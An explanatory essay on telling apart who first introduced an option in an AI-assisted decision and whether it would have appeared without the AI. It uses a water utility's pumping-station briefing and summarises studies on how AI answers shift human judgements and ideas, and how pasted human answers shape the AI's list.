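Both kinds of influence can occur in one short conversation. On 4 March the engineer asks the assistant how to keep customers supplied while contractors replace the pumps. Because she has asked about the construction period, the assistant suggests a backup pipe from the neighbouring station. This suggestion makes her wonder how much the utility needs the old station, so she asks whether a wider pipe could carry the full summer demand. The assistant replies that it could, and that the old station would then be needed only in emergencies. On 6 March she writes in the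 briefing: "Lay a pipe from a neighbouring station and close the old one."

She wrote every word of that option, though the log already records that it came from the assistant's mention of a backup pipe. That mention may in turn have depended on her question, because the assistant might never have brought up a pipe if she had asked which pumps to buy. If the option needed both contributions, it makes no sense to ask what percentage came from each.

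### Two meanings of "it came from the AI"

In a decision log, an element's origin is whoever first introduced it. A board member who asks whether an option came from AI may mean something else, namely whether the option would have appeared without the AI. That question is counterfactual, meaning that it concerns something that did not happen. The two questions can have different answers:

| | It would have appeared without the AI | It would not have appeared without the AI |
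|---|---|---|
| **The assistant introduced it** | Contamination, if the engineer would have listed it after reading the customer's complaint | Contamination, if nobody else would have connected the complaint with the construction work |
| **A person introduced it** | Refurbishing the pumps, which the engineer proposed by email before anyone used the assistant | Closing the old station, if the engineer would not have thought of it without the backup pipe |

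A complete log can show which row an element belongs in, but normally not which column, because it records only what happened. Contamination therefore appears in both columns, and no further detail about the chat of 4 March would show which column it belongs in.

Asking the engineer doesn't help much, since people forget where their ideas came from and often don't notice being influenced. Investigators also can't rerun her thinking without the agent's answer, the way they can rerun an AI agent without her question. Checking dates seems to work better. For the refurbishment option, the date of the engineer's email rules out any influence from the assistant.

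### Writing a list before seeing the AI's

A team can produce such evidence on purpose:

1. Before anyone opens the assistant, each person writes down the goals, options and risks they would include, and saves the list with the date.
2. Someone gives the assistant the facts in a new chat, without anybody's list, and saves its answer.
3. The team compares the lists and writes the briefing, leaving the originals unchanged.

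If flooding is on the engineer's first list, she didn't need the assistant to think of it. If it is only on the assistant's list, that is weaker evidence that she did need the assistant, because she might have thought of flooding a week later or heard about it from a colleague. An option on neither list, such as closing the station, is still hard to attribute to either of them.

People have to save the list they made before seeing the AI's, because they may revise their views once they see it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed.

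The new chat is just as important. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some read the AI's analysis first. The others wrote their own diagnoses first and pasted them in with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. Going first kept the AI from influencing the doctors' initial diagnoses, but pasting those diagnoses in exposed the AI to their influence.

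The trial also gives some idea of what is lost when doctors go first. Doctors who went first scored 82% on average and those who read the AI's analysis first scored 85%, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The three-point gap between the two orders could easily be chance, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better. Some of that advantage may have come from getting an AI analysis that didn't repeat their own. Going first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, but that difference could also be chance.

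*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer benefit. Qin and colleagues asked 60 people for ideas to support a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half had GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own before they could use it. The second group produced more ideas, and their ideas resembled the AI's less, but they spent about 24% longer on the task. However, the researchers measured resemblance by comparing words, so an AI idea that someone had thoroughly reworded, as the engineer did with "contamination", would have looked original.

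Staff may not object to writing their own list first. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes workshops in which teams listed the possible benefits and harms of a new AI product. One participant said that nobody wanted to use the AI tool "until we'd come up with our own ideas first". Teams turned to it mostly when they were stuck or short of time. Another participant noticed that under time pressure people became "less critical of what the tool said", so a team that writes its own list first should also leave enough time to question the AI's list.

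### Comparing groups with and without AI

The other way to study the counterfactual is to give the same problem to teams with AI and teams without it. Govers and colleagues did this in ten of their workshops, with 54 people. For a chatbot companion, teams with AI listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. For a system that allocates kidneys to patients, they listed 46 and 42. Outside raters judged the AI-assisted teams' risks for the chatbot more plausible and more severe, but found little difference for the kidney system, which required more specialist knowledge.

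The risks people came up with themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model might get wrong. A team that relied on the AI might therefore end up with a longer but narrower list. Each of these comparisons involved only two or three teams per side, though, so one unusually talkative team could have changed the counts.

Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025), in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, ran a much larger experiment on problem framing itself. In their example of reframing, people in an office complain about slow lifts, and a designer who treats the problem as boring waits rather than slow machinery can improve the waiting area. The researchers randomly assigned designers to reframe a social problem alone or with GPT-4o. Expert designers who didn't know who had used AI then rated the results. Among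 the 280 people whose work the researchers analysed, AI made no significant difference to how novel or useful the frames were. The designers who used AI also didn't feel less ownership of their frames.

The result is evidence against a large average gain in quality from that 2024 model. It doesn't show that the AI left the frames unchanged, because two groups can frame a problem differently and still get the same ratings. The average also hid a gap among designers using AI, where those who understood reframing well produced more novel frames than those who didn't. Designers working alone showed no such gap. The comparison is slightly less reliable than a fully randomized one because the researchers removed people who were given AI but didn't use it.

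Even a perfect experiment of this kind would give the utility only a probability. Suppose researchers gave the pumping station problem to 200 teams, chosen at random to work with or without AI, and 75 of the 100 teams with AI listed flooding, compared with 45 of the 100 without it. Leaving chance variation aside:

1. If the teams with AI had worked without it, about 45 of them would have listed flooding. The AI therefore raised the number by 30.
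2. If the AI never caused a team to leave flooding out, exactly 30 of the 75 teams listed it because of the AI, or 40%.
3. The AI may also have distracted some teams from flooding. About 55 of the 100 would not have listed it on their own, and at most all 55 of those are among the 75. The share could therefore be as high as 73%.

So if a team with AI listed flooding, the chance that it would not have listed it without AI is between 40% and 73%. Testing more teams would make the 75 and the 45 more precise, but a range would remain because nobody can observe the same team both with and without AI. The utility's engineers may also know their site better than the teams in the experiment did. If one of them had written "flooding" on a dated list before opening the assistant, the board would learn more about this briefing from that list than from the other 200 teams.
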